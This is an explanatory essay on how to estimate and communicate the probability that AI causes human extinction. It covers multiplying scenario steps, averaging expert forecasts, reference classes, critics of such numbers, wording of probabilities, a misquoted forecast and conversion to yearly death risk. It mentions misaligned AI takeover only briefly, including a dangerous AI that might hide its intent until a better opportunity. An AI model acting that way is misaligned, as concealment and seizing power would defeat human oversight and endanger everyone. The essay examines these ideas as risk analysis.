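A list of things that must all go wrong also gives a lower estimate as it gets longer, since few people will give 99% to any step. Five steps at 90% each come to 59%, while ten come to 35%. The forecaster Eli Lifland worries about this in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, where he also cites Soares's concern that the risk might have the opposite structure, with several separate ways for things to go wrong. Someone who gives even odds to each of five steps would put the risk at 3% if disaster requires all five to go wrong, but at 97% if survival requires all five to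 go right.

The truth is probably a mixture. A shutdown after a near miss would prevent disaster once, but people might have to do the same with the next system and with every other company's systems. Lifland thinks Carlsmith's framing directs attention to avoiding a catastrophe, when the goal should be to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. A reader who has multiplied the probabilities of a list of failures can test the result by considering the implied probability that no disaster happens. Rob Bensinger did this with Carlsmith's estimate in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, pointing out that a 5% risk means about 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which he thought was far too confident.

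People also forget that a calculation covers only the route it describes. The full probability is the chance of extinction by that route plus the chance by every other route, and leaving out the second part assumes that it is zero. Carlsmith's 5% leaves out people using AI to do terrible things, and he would have added a percentage point or two just for power-seeking scenarios that don't quite fit his premises. The reviewer put the probability of AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at perhaps 8%, about three times the 2.6% from the multiplication.

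Changing the numbers doesn't test the list itself. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the key parameters as contested, so even Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% leaves out part of the uncertainty.

In a later essay, Carlsmith describes a check that works with any list. Many people become more worried each time a company releases a more impressive model. If they expect this to happen, they should be more worried already. Someone who says 2% today, but expects an even chance that the next model will raise their estimate to 20%, is being inconsistent, because half of 20% is 10%, so their estimate today should be at least that high.

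### Averaging other people's estimates

Someone who doesn't trust their own judgement of the steps can defer to people who know more, but the choice of whom to ask can matter more than any later arithmetic. A reader's comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, whose 13 members gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Even if only a quarter of such takeovers led to extinction, the chance of extinction would be about 6%, some 16 times the 0.38% from the superforecasters in FRI's tournament.

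After choosing which experts to include, one still has to choose how to average their estimates. Suppose three experts give 0.1%, 10% and 90%. The last column of the table shows how each average changes if the most optimistic expert lowers their estimate from 0.1% to one in a million.

| Method | Result | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 33% | 33% |
| Median | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 9% | 1% |

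The geometric mean of the three experts' odds is the cube root of their product. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the experts' odds are about 0.001, 0.11 and 9. Their product is about 0.001, and its cube root is 0.1, which corresponds to a probability of 9%.

The arithmetic mean is right for someone who thinks that exactly one of the three experts has the correct probability but has no idea which one. The 90% estimate then has a one-in-three chance of being correct, so it adds 30 percentage points to the mean whatever the other two estimates are. This means a single alarmist can largely determine the result. The median is less sensitive to extreme estimates and would stay at 10% even if the 90% became 11%, but it therefore ignores how far the other two estimates are from the middle one.

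The geometric mean gives an extremely low estimate as much influence as an extremely high one. If all the experts later learn the same fact, revising each estimate and then averaging gives the same result as revising the average, which is not true of the arithmetic mean. However, a single forecast of exactly zero makes the result zero, and FRI's tournament had seven such forecasts.

Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, shows how much depends on the choice of average. He treated the AI risk community's estimates as a spread of possible worlds, some much more dangerous than others, and found that the geometric mean of the risk was about 1.6%. He thinks it more likely than not that the risk in our world is below 3%. A reader objected that the geometric mean is the wrong way to average over worlds, and was right. If there is an even chance that the risk in our world is 20% or 0.1%, our chance of disaster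 is about 10%, while the geometric mean is 1.4%. Bates may well be right that most of the possible worlds are fairly safe, but the few dangerous ones still account for most of the risk.

For the same reason, a low estimate is less stable than a moderate one. Someone who estimates 1% but then concedes a 2% chance that the right answer is 30% and an 8% chance that it is zero should raise the estimate to 1.5%.

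The best way to combine experts' estimates also depends on whether the experts have separate evidence. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) considers two imaginary experts who give 15% and 20%. If they have read the same articles and drawn slightly different conclusions, the combined figure should lie between the two, and the geometric mean of their odds gives about 17%. If each has independent reasons to think catastrophe unlikely, those reasons add up and the combined figure falls to 4.2%. It rises to 32% if each has found some independent evidence for catastrophe and knows nothing about the rest. AI experts have mostly read the same arguments, so something close to an ordinary average is probably best for them. Asking a chatbot adds little, since Kauk found reason to think that its answer largely repeats theirs.

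### Counting similar cases

Many forecasters begin with a reference class, a group of similar past cases, and then adjust for how the current case differs. Extinction by AI doesn't obviously belong to any class, but people have proposed several.

*Homo sapiens* has survived for roughly 300,000 years, which suggests that long-standing dangers carry an extinction risk of about one in 30,000 per decade. AI is a new danger, so past technologies might be a closer comparison. None has killed everyone, although few of them could have. Another starting point is the death tolls of wars and epidemics, since an AI would probably kill people through one or the other. In those records, the largest disasters are so much rarer than the smaller ones that a death toll of 100% looks orders of magnitude less likely than one of 10%. That pattern might not hold if an intelligent agent behind the disaster wanted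 to kill everyone.

Failed predictions of doom are a popular reference class because there are so many of them. An old rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a chance of one in *n* + 2 to something that has failed to happen *n* times in a row. The next prophecy therefore has about a 2% chance of coming true after 50 failures and a 0.1% chance after 1,000, so the estimate depends on whether one counts every preacher who named a date. The record is also biased, because nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction.

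People who are worried about AI use a reference class of their own, cases in which a more intelligent species meets a less intelligent one. Lohn reports that this precedent swayed the worried group in FRI's study, while the sceptics relied on the precedent that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The worried group put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%.

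The choice of reference class therefore decides most of the answer. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will compare it with other tools, and someone who thinks of it as a new kind of creature will compare it with creatures. A person who mixes the classes still has to choose how much weight to give each. If they give 90% weight to "tool", with a risk of 0.01%, and 10% to "creature", with a risk of 30%, the combined risk is about 3%. Nearly all of that comes from "creature", and no count of past cases can supply its 10% weight.

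### The objection that no number is justified

A growing number of critics think it is a mistake to estimate the probability of extinction from AI at all. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that averaging experts' hunches only turns many baseless numbers into one. Even Hinton, after giving the BBC his 10% estimate, added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

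The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most thorough case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They republished it in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a preface arguing that the estimates had become no more rigorous. They think a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic. One is to generalise from a reference class of past cases, but they argue that we can learn nothing from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

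Another way is to deduce the probability from a theory. This works for asteroids. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the large ones. Data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how technology and governments will develop.

That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons participants in FRI's tournament gave for their forecasts and found the same speculation that ordinary people engage in. One idea was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

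People normally accept a forecaster's unexplained judgement if the forecaster has often been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why this doesn't work for extinction risk. One forecaster always knows the true probability of an event. Another knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Showing reliably which forecaster is better would take about 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. We therefore can't tell from someone's good record on elections and wars whether they exaggerate tiny risks.

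They suspect that the exaggeration is real, and attribute it to self-selection and to the culture of the AI safety community, where a high P(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. They deliberately leave aside reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify the estimate. That may be a fair rule for legislation, but a person deciding how to live has no reason to correct for errors in only one direction.

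Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim to public policy. They accept in principle that people can give probabilities to unique events, and they allow that such forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision makers. Someone could agree with their whole argument and still make a private estimate, as long as they didn't mistake it for a measurement.

In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz goes further, saying that the predictions "are all over the place because we are clueless". She also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than those who give much higher figures. These two views are hard to reconcile, because anyone who can tell which of two forecasts is closer to the truth has some idea of the probability.

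Véliz's other objection is to the effect predictions have on people. In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, she calls many of them "power plays in disguise", and she fears that a frightened public will freeze or hand more power to companies that promise safety. That is a reason to be careful about broadcasting an estimate, but it doesn't bear on whether the estimate is correct. A frightening forecast could also do good if it prompted people to prevent what it described.

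Tim Harford, writing in the Financial Times in September 2026, doubts that P(doom) estimates help even when they are right. He recalls a big manufacturer of mainframe computers that had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. It had not thought seriously about whether that power would come from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles, so even a perfect forecast would have been little use. Harford suspects that people may swap P(doom) figures to avoid the serious conversation about how to stop AI from killing everyone. Carlsmith's method is less open to this complaint, because anyone who uses it has to say what they think will happen at each step.

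### What the defenders reply

The most common reply is that decisions imply a number whether or not anyone states it. Suppose a government could remove the whole risk of extinction from AI for a decade by spending $8 billion, and that it values each of the world's eight billion lives at $1 million. If it refuses only because of the cost, it is acting as though the risk were below one in a million. It could also refuse because it doubted the plan would work, so choices show at most a rough upper or lower limit. The implied number may also be wrong. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that the theory of subjective probability requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another. Estimates of 0.1% and 90% can both meet that requirement.

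Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that governments don't need a probability estimate, because they can choose policies that help across a wide range of possible risks and do no harm if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary, and that the policies should also be good ones if the risk turns out to be high. This reply is awkward for the critics, because ruling out drastic measures takes some confidence that the risk is not enormous.

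Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, writes in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities let people track who is consistently accurate about AI progress. A person who predicts "serious dangers ahead" can claim to have been right almost whatever happens.

Lohn accepts much of the criticism and proposes a different way to express ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to a degree of 1/6, which he calls Belief. Up to four sides could have stars, which gives a Plausibility of 4/6. From the sides you have seen, you might estimate a single probability of 1/3, but that figure wouldn't show how much you don't know, as the gap between 1/6 and 4/6 does.

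Two experts can both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% while knowing very different amounts. One might feel fully informed, so that Belief and Plausibility are both 25%. The other might have almost no evidence either way, with a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%, and still say 25% because the little evidence against catastrophe is three times as strong as the little evidence for it. Lohn therefore recommends that policymakers ask experts how strong the evidence is on each side, as well as how likely the catastrophe is.

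Lohn's method requires people to admit how little they know, but it gives no guidance on what to do about it. Lohn concedes that Belief and Plausibility are also attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that different rules for combining them can give strange results. Someone who arrives at a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7% for extinction has an honest description of their ignorance, but still has to settle on a narrower estimate before making any decision that depends on the risk.

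The most promising reply is to forecast smaller disasters, because people can observe whether they happen and score the forecasts. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, is involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), in which AI systems forecast how likely AI is to cause disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of 10% of the world's population. Harford reports that these systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute now puts similar questions to human experts and superforecasters, according to its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

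People will learn something if billion-pound AI disasters become common, or fail to appear when forecasters expected them, but it is less clear how much they will learn about the risk of extinction. Astronomers can extrapolate from small asteroids to large ones because the same physics governs both, but an AI that crashes a payment system by mistake may have little in common with one that sets out to kill everyone. A dangerous AI might also cause no small disasters while it waited for a better opportunity. A forecaster with an excellent score for predicting accidents that kill a thousand people could still exaggerate or underestimate the rarest risks without anyone noticing, as Narayanan and Kapoor warn.

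It may be more useful to look for early events that would change people's minds. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find such events systematically. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 forecasting questions whose answers should shift a person's estimate of the risk. Anyone can do a small version of this by writing next to their own estimate which events in the next two years would double or halve it.

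## Stating the estimate so that it is understood

People often describe the chance of extinction from AI as "nonzero", but a listener learns almost nothing from the word. Taken literally, it excludes only a probability of exactly zero, and people rarely discuss events that have no chance of happening. It applies both to a particular newborn's chance of becoming president of the United States (about one in 10 million) and to a tossed coin's chance of landing tails. In the table of famous people's P(doom) that Shendruk compiled, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has ">0%" and Yudkowsky has ">95%". Both entries could be correct even if the two men held the same estimate, because any probability above 95% is also above 0%.

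In conversation, "nonzero" means more than "above zero", and what it means depends on the speaker. An engineer who says that a lift has a nonzero chance of failing usually means that the lift is safe. Axios used "non-zero chance" for news that had shaken the world, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the phrase as a warning, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone*.

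Even a speaker's general attitude is a poor guide to the number they have in mind. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes an example in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. An interviewer on a New York Times podcast asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. As Karger remembers it, she said that she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a low figure. When the interviewer asked whether she meant zero, she said no, maybe 15%, which is higher than Hinton's 10%.

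### How people read words for probability

Other words have the same problem. When researchers asked people what percentage "possible" meant, the middle half of the answers could span up to 43 percentage points, according to *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*. People also interpret the same phrase differently depending on what it describes. *Using specific language to describe risk and probability* notes that people take a "slight chance" of rain to mean a higher probability in London than in Madrid, because they know that it rains more in London. According to *Lost in translation*, a paper on translating such phrases, people also read a phrase as a higher probability when it describes something terrible than when it describes something neutral. Extinction is about as terrible as an outcome can be, and readers have no past cases to guide them, so "a slight chance of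 extinction" is especially easy to misread.

American adults seem to rate extinction from AI as less likely when they answer in words than when they give a percentage. In one survey, an estimated 66% called it "not at all likely", according to *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*. When a later survey asked for a percentage, the most common answer was about 1% but the median was about 15%, as Rethink Priorities reported. If the two samples held similar views, at least 16% of Americans would describe a probability of 15% or more as "not at all likely".

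The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, tries to solve this problem by giving seven such terms fixed meanings. "Very likely", for example, means a probability of at least 90%, as Fordham University explains. David Budescu, a psychologist there, worked with colleagues in 24 countries to test whether the public reads the terms as the IPCC intends. One group saw only the words, and another also saw their numerical ranges. Only 27% of the first group understood the terms correctly, compared with 40% of the second, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma. People generally read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they took unlikely events to be more probable than the scientists meant.

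Adding the numbers helped, but most people still misinterpreted the words even with the definition in front of them. Budescu suspected that their own opinions of how likely the events were had affected their answers. A listener who already thinks AI is harmless might also let that opinion affect how they interpret someone else's 5%. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to print a range beside each word and narrow it where the data allowed, for example to "likely (65%–75%)".

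The IPCC's words are least useful for very small probabilities. Its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so it would apply equally to the superforecasters' 0.38% and to one in a billion.

Two phrases for the same low probability can also leave different impressions. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues report eight experiments with 4,150 participants in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. People thought scientists agreed less about an outcome described as "unlikely" than about one described as having "a small probability". "AI is unlikely to kill everyone" also directs attention to the reasons it won't happen, while "there is a small chance that AI will kill everyone" directs attention to the reasons it might. Someone who uses only one of these sentences sways the listener, perhaps without meaning to.

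### Very small numbers

Numbers far from everyday experience are hard to understand. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with FRI, explains that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but tend to treat it as much bigger than it is when asked to think about it. This makes tiny probabilities hard to study, because asking people about one changes how they judge it.

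Familiar comparisons can help. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American was to die of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she raised her guess to one in 70,000, close to the right answer of about one in 50,000.

FRI tried something similar with extinction. Alongside its 2022 tournament, it surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and US, who gave their estimates as percentages. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities, including a coin toss, death by lightning and a newborn becoming president, and then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The table shows the median answers for the period to 2100.

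| Outcome | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | Factor by which the answer fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

FRI had changed only the way it asked the question, so no new argument about AI could have caused this fall. But it had changed both the format of the answer and the examples beside it, so we can't tell from the result which mattered more. A reader of the report suggested testing the two changes separately, by giving some people the same rare events in percentages and others a "1-in-X" question with everyday examples such as the roll of a die.

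One in 15 million is hard to defend, even though people gave the lower answers after seeing something to compare with. An asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs strikes roughly once in 100 million years, which gives a chance of about one in 1.3 million by 2100. To put extinction from all causes at one in 15 million, someone would have to think that humanity had a better than 90% chance of surviving such an impact and that nothing else was a significant danger.

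Many respondents may not have meant the number literally. FRI later removed the rarest examples from the list, and several people chose the lowest remaining number. Karger says they may have been badly calibrated, or may have been trying to say that the risk was very low. In the second case, they were using a number in place of a word, much as Khan did with 15%.

When he gave the interview, FRI had not yet tried the new format on experts or superforecasters. It would probably change their answers less, since many had a settled opinion or long practice with probabilities. But until someone tests them, we don't know how much the familiar 5% and 10% figures from surveys of researchers depend on the question having asked for a percentage.

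Anyone can run the same check on their own estimate. A 2% chance is one in 50, or 6,000 times the lifetime chance of being killed by lightning. Someone who would say "2%" but not "6,000 times as likely as being killed by lightning" doesn't yet have a stable estimate to report. Small estimates also need careful rounding. Karger points out that the difference between 0.3% and 3% matters far more in a calculation of expected damage than the difference between 50% and 60%, because 3% is ten times 0.3%. Reporting 0.3% as "under 5%" therefore leaves out most of the information in the estimate.

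### How a ten-year forecast became a four-year one

Even a clear number can be misreported. In September 2026 The Irish Times published a column asking why anyone would invest in a pension when there was a more than 10% chance that all humans would be killed by the time of the next football World Cup, in 2030. The column attributed this forecast to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic. The figure was Hubinger's, for "within the next decade", and he still works at Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) reported. The whistleblower was Coxon, who had named the end of the decade but given no probability, so the column combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date.

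Shendruk made the same mistake about the date. She quoted Hubinger's post accurately in her newsletter, but three paragraphs later described it as a greater than 10% chance that AI would destroy us "by 2030". Axios also quoted the post in full, but wrote in its introduction that the researchers had warned of destruction "this decade".

Hubinger's wording made the slip easy. He was replying to a post about "the end of the decade" and began by saying that its author was correct, but then wrote "the next decade", which sounds similar. If he had written "by September 2036", the difference would have been clear.

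The error makes the forecast much more alarming. If Hubinger meant exactly 10% and thought the risk was the same every year, he would put the risk by the end of 2030 at about 4%. Someone who believed the risk was 10% by 2030, and expected it to continue at that rate, would put it at more than 20% by 2036.

Retelling may make this kind of error more likely. In experiments where people pass a message along a chain, the message contains more negative statements at each step, especially if people dread the topic. Showing people the original again does little to undo the change. A later correction may not work, so it is worth making the first statement hard to misquote.

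A reader who sees only "10%" also misses the ten-year period and the fact that Hubinger was worried about future systems, both of which GDN Online reported. That reader might reasonably think he was talking about the chatbot on their phone. GDN Online also noted that he had not said how he thought AI could wipe people out, so even a careful reporter could not have passed on his reasons.

### A complete statement

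A person who now says "There's a small but nonzero chance that AI kills us all" could say this instead:

> I think there is about a 2% chance, or one in 50, that AI will kill every human by the end of 2050. That assumes an even chance that somebody builds superhuman AI by then, and a 4% chance of extinction if they do. Better evidence could easily move me to 0.5% or 8%. I got the figure by guessing at each step and comparing the result with surveys.

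The 2% is invented, and someone else could use the same wording for 0.001% or 60%. The statement needs its outcome, time horizon, condition, range and basis because each prevents a different misunderstanding.

The phrase "killed every human being" keeps a listener from counting disasters that leave survivors. Soumaya Keynes, in a Financial Times column that El Cronista published in Spanish, advises people to first decide exactly what they mean by the end of the world, because killing everybody would probably be quite hard. She mentions a forecaster who thought that killer robots would be limited by their batteries and the amount of ammunition they could carry. Anyone persuaded by this should give a separate figure for lesser catastrophes.

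A calendar year is also safer than a phrase like "the next decade" because if a newspaper quotes the phrase in 2029 without its original date, readers will think the forecast runs to 2039.

The condition attached to an estimate can change the figure several-fold. Hadshar reported that in FRI's tournament, the superforecasters' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI more than quadrupled when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) would exist by 2070. Quoting only the lower figure hides that it is low partly because the superforecasters doubted that such systems would exist by then.

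Giving a range and a basis helps avoid false precision. Keynes contrasts AI with Russian roulette, where the chance of dying is known to be one in six. With AI, nobody knows the rules or the full set of possible outcomes, so the uncertainty is much greater than a precise P(doom) suggests. The range in the example shows how far the speaker thinks better evidence could move them. It doesn't mean that there is a hidden true probability between 0.5% and 8%. A speaker who had borrowed the 2% from a friend should say so, so that listeners don't count the same estimate twice.

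Few people will say all this in conversation, and a headline writer will cut most of it, so the number, the outcome and the year should go in the same short clause, where it is hard to quote one without the others. "I'd guess a 2% chance that AI kills everyone by 2050" takes about as long to say as the vague version. Someone can still copy the sentence correctly and then paraphrase it wrongly, as Shendruk did.

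### Adding "but I'm fine"

Many people who give an estimate follow it with a remark about their mood. The Irish Times column ended by putting the odds of humans still existing in 2030 at almost 90% and advising readers to make the most of it.

The best reason to say "I think it's about 2%, and I'm still enjoying my life", rather than give only the number, is that a listener may otherwise assume that the speaker is desperate, or that anyone who accepts the number ought to be. The added remark separates the estimate from how the speaker feels, and it can also make it easier for a frightened person to listen. A common rule in public health is that when a risk upsets people, you should deal with their distress before arguing about its size.

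AI is especially likely to cause such distress. *Risk and uncertainty communication* (Spiegelhalter, 2017) reviewed research on how people respond to risks and listed "fear factors" that make a risk seem greater. People perceive a risk as greater if it is uncontrollable, could be catastrophic or fatal, is poorly understood, is new, or does its harm after a delay. Keynes applies this list to AI and gives it the highest rating. A 2% chance of dying from AI may therefore feel worse than a 2% chance of dying from a familiar cause such as heart disease, and a calm tone might partly correct for this.

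But some of these factors are also reasons to think that the risk is large. The main argument for expecting extinction is that people may not be able to understand or control a superintelligent system. Someone who dismissed their fear as a typical reaction to an uncontrollable risk would also be dismissing this argument. It is more reasonable to discount fear that comes from novelty, although novelty also means that nobody has had much practice at preventing the harm.

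Keynes warns that mental shortcuts can mislead people in either direction. Constant talk of P(doom) makes disaster easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely, but nobody has ever experienced human extinction, so people may underestimate its probability. Irritation at a new data centre humming next door might raise someone's estimate, while dislike of the people who give the warnings might lower it. A speaker who adds "but don't worry" to correct an overestimate may therefore be making an underestimate worse.

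The most serious objection to the remark "But I'm fine" is that listeners use a speaker's tone as evidence. Psychologists tested this with changes in rainfall caused by climate change. People who thought a change was more severe described it in more concerned wording, and people who read that wording judged the change to be more severe than those who read unconcerned wording about the same change. This inference is sensible, because tone usually reveals what someone thinks. "But I'm fine" is a much stronger signal than a slightly unconcerned phrase about rain, so a listener could easily conclude that the speaker doesn't really believe the 2%.

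Coxon thinks something like this is happening to the public. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their phrasing in the press to sound sensible, but that he hears the same people express fear in private. Marks's post gives this some support, since he wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Such softening would not be unusual. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) write in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* that many people avoid being open about what they don't know because they fear how their audience will react.

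However, Coxon may overestimate how frightened his colleagues are. In FRI's tournament, the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Coxon was worried enough to resign, and he may have better remembered the private conversations that matched his fears.

Speakers are less likely to be misread if they explain why they are calm. "2%, but I'm fine" seems to partly retract the estimate, a problem the speaker can avoid by saying "I'm fine, because worrying more wouldn't make it less likely." It also helps to say what one wants done. Someone who hears "I'm enjoying my life, and I'd vote for strict rules on AI tomorrow" is unlikely to conclude that the speaker thinks the danger is imaginary.

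It is also better to describe one's own mood than to prescribe someone else's. Speakers are in a good position to report "I'm enjoying my life", but the advice "Enjoy your life" may be unwelcome to someone who has young children or who works on the problem and feels responsible for it, and they may hear it as a request to stop talking.

### The suspicion of marketing

Coxon accuses insiders of saying too little in public, but many critics accuse them of saying too much. These critics say that talk of extinction advertises the product and invites regulation that only large companies can afford. Shendruk adds that it distracts people from the harm AI is already doing, such as fraud with faked videos. Véliz told The Irish Times that the warnings might be a marketing strategy, "at least in part", for some of the people who issue them.

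If the warnings were mainly marketing, insiders should sound more relaxed in private than in public. The limited evidence suggests the reverse. Besides Coxon's account, Axios reporters say they talked to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months, and that these people sounded increasingly frightened. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a conversation with a reporter is not really private, and someone who wanted to promote a company could pretend to be frightened there too. Axios also admits that nobody outside the companies can check the warnings.

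Also, if people gave high estimates in order to sell AI, we would expect the highest to come from those with the most to sell. But Altman's estimate is the lowest in Shendruk's table, and the highest is from Yudkowsky, who sells books but wants the whole field shut down. Half of the AI researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave 10% or more, and a high answer on a questionnaire would do little for any company's share price. Goedecke points out that the fear is also older than the products. A person can have many reasons for saving, so what researchers do with their savings is weak evidence of their sincerity, though some people would rather judge them by it.

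Hubinger's post would have been a strange advertisement, since he admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. A cynic could reply that the admission still promotes the product by making it sound powerful. But if admitting failure counts as marketing just as promising success does, nothing an employee said could be evidence against the theory that such statements are marketing.

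Even so, a company may not need to invent a frightening estimate if it already employs people who sincerely hold one. It can choose which of them to put in front of reporters, and it can propose rules that suit it. Véliz also worries about companies that sell protection from a danger they are helping to create. She compares their executives to the bankers of 2008, because the people who decide how much risk to take don't bear most of it. A reader can therefore accept that Hubinger is sincere about the 10% and still ask who would profit from the regulations his employer supports.

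## Converting the estimate into a personal risk

For anyone who would otherwise live another ten years, a 10% chance of human extinction in that time is also a 10% chance of dying. People already live with other risks of death, which governments publish as yearly rates. Converting an extinction estimate into a yearly rate lets people compare it with those risks, such as the risk of dying at age 70 or while driving to work.

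### From a total to a yearly rate

The simplest conversion assumes that the danger is the same every year. Let p be the probability of extinction within T years, and let h be the annual hazard, the chance of dying in a given year for those still alive at its start. If h is constant, the probability of surviving all T years is e^(−hT), which must equal 1 − p. Taking logarithms gives the formula:

e^(−hT) = 1 − p

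h = −ln(1 − p) / T

For a 10% risk over ten years, −ln(0.9) is about 0.105, so the hazard h is 1.05% a year. Dividing 10% by ten gives 1%, which is close enough for most purposes, but this shortcut fails when the risk is large. A 90% risk over ten years is a 21% chance of dying each year, not 9%, because only people who survived the earlier years face each year's risk. The hazard is a continuous rate, so the chance of dying within one year is 1 − e^(−h). The two differ noticeably only when h is high. For a 50% risk over ten years, h is 6.9% and the yearly chance is 6.7%.

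Small risks are easier to read in micromorts, a unit introduced by the decision analyst Ronald Howard. One micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death, so a 1% chance is 10,000 micromorts.

The table below converts four estimates and compares them with ordinary risks in the United States. The death rates by age come from the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses deaths in 2023. The driving figures use the 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). At that rate, 10,000 miles of driving carry about 110 micromorts. The rate includes deaths of pedestrians and passengers, so it is only a rough guide to a driver's own risk.

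| Extinction estimate | Chance per year | Micromorts per year | Americans with a similar yearly death rate | Driving with the same risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% over 78 years | 0.005% | 49 | None (below the rate at every age) | 4,400 miles |
| 5% over 30 years | 0.17% | 1,700 | Men of 26, women of 41 | 155,000 miles |
| 10% over 10 years | 1.05% | 10,500 | Men of 59, women of 65 | 950,000 miles |
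| 50% over 10 years | 6.7% | 67,000 | Men of 82, women of 84 | 6.1 million miles |

The top row is the median superforecaster's estimate for 2022 to 2100. The yearly risk is about half the death rate of nine-year-old girls, the safest group in the life table, or about the risk of making six parachute jumps a year. The 10% row is the lower bound of Hubinger's "more than 10%" within a decade. Based on past death rates, its yearly risk is about that of attempting the Matterhorn nearly four times a year.

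### The same risk at different ages

An extinction risk is roughly the same for everyone, but the risk of dying from other causes rises steeply with age. The next table compares a 10% extinction risk over ten years with the chance of dying from everything else.

| Age | Men's yearly death rate | Women's yearly death rate | AI risk compared with men's rate | AI risk compared with women's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
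| 10 | 0.013% | 0.010% | 84 times | 104 times |
| 30 | 0.21% | 0.09% | 5 times | 12 times |
| 50 | 0.51% | 0.30% | 2 times | 3.5 times |
| 70 | 2.3% | 1.5% | 0.5 times | 0.7 times |

A man of 70 who accepts this estimate is still more likely to die of something else in the coming year. A man of 30 would be five times as likely to die from AI as from all other causes combined. If the risk were instead 5% over 30 years, he would be slightly less likely to die from AI than from other causes. A woman of 30 would still be about twice as likely to die from AI as from other causes.

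Yearly rates can make a risk seem negligible, so it also helps to compare risks over a whole working life. *Disability and Death Probability Tables for Insured Workers* (Maleh, Yaw and Bosley, 2026) gives an American worker who turns 20 in 2026 and has Social Security coverage a 13% chance of dying before normal retirement age. For men the figure is 17%. Adding an unrelated 10% risk of extinction over the same period raises the worker's chance of dying before retirement to about 22%. Adding a 5% risk raises it to about 17%. Women's risk starts below the 13% average, so a young woman who accepted the 5% estimate would still have a better chance of reaching retirement than the average young man has without it.

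### Expected years lost

A person who dies at 30 loses more years of life than one who dies at 80, but a yearly rate doesn't show this difference. Expected years lost accounts for it by multiplying the chance of dying by the number of years a death would take away.

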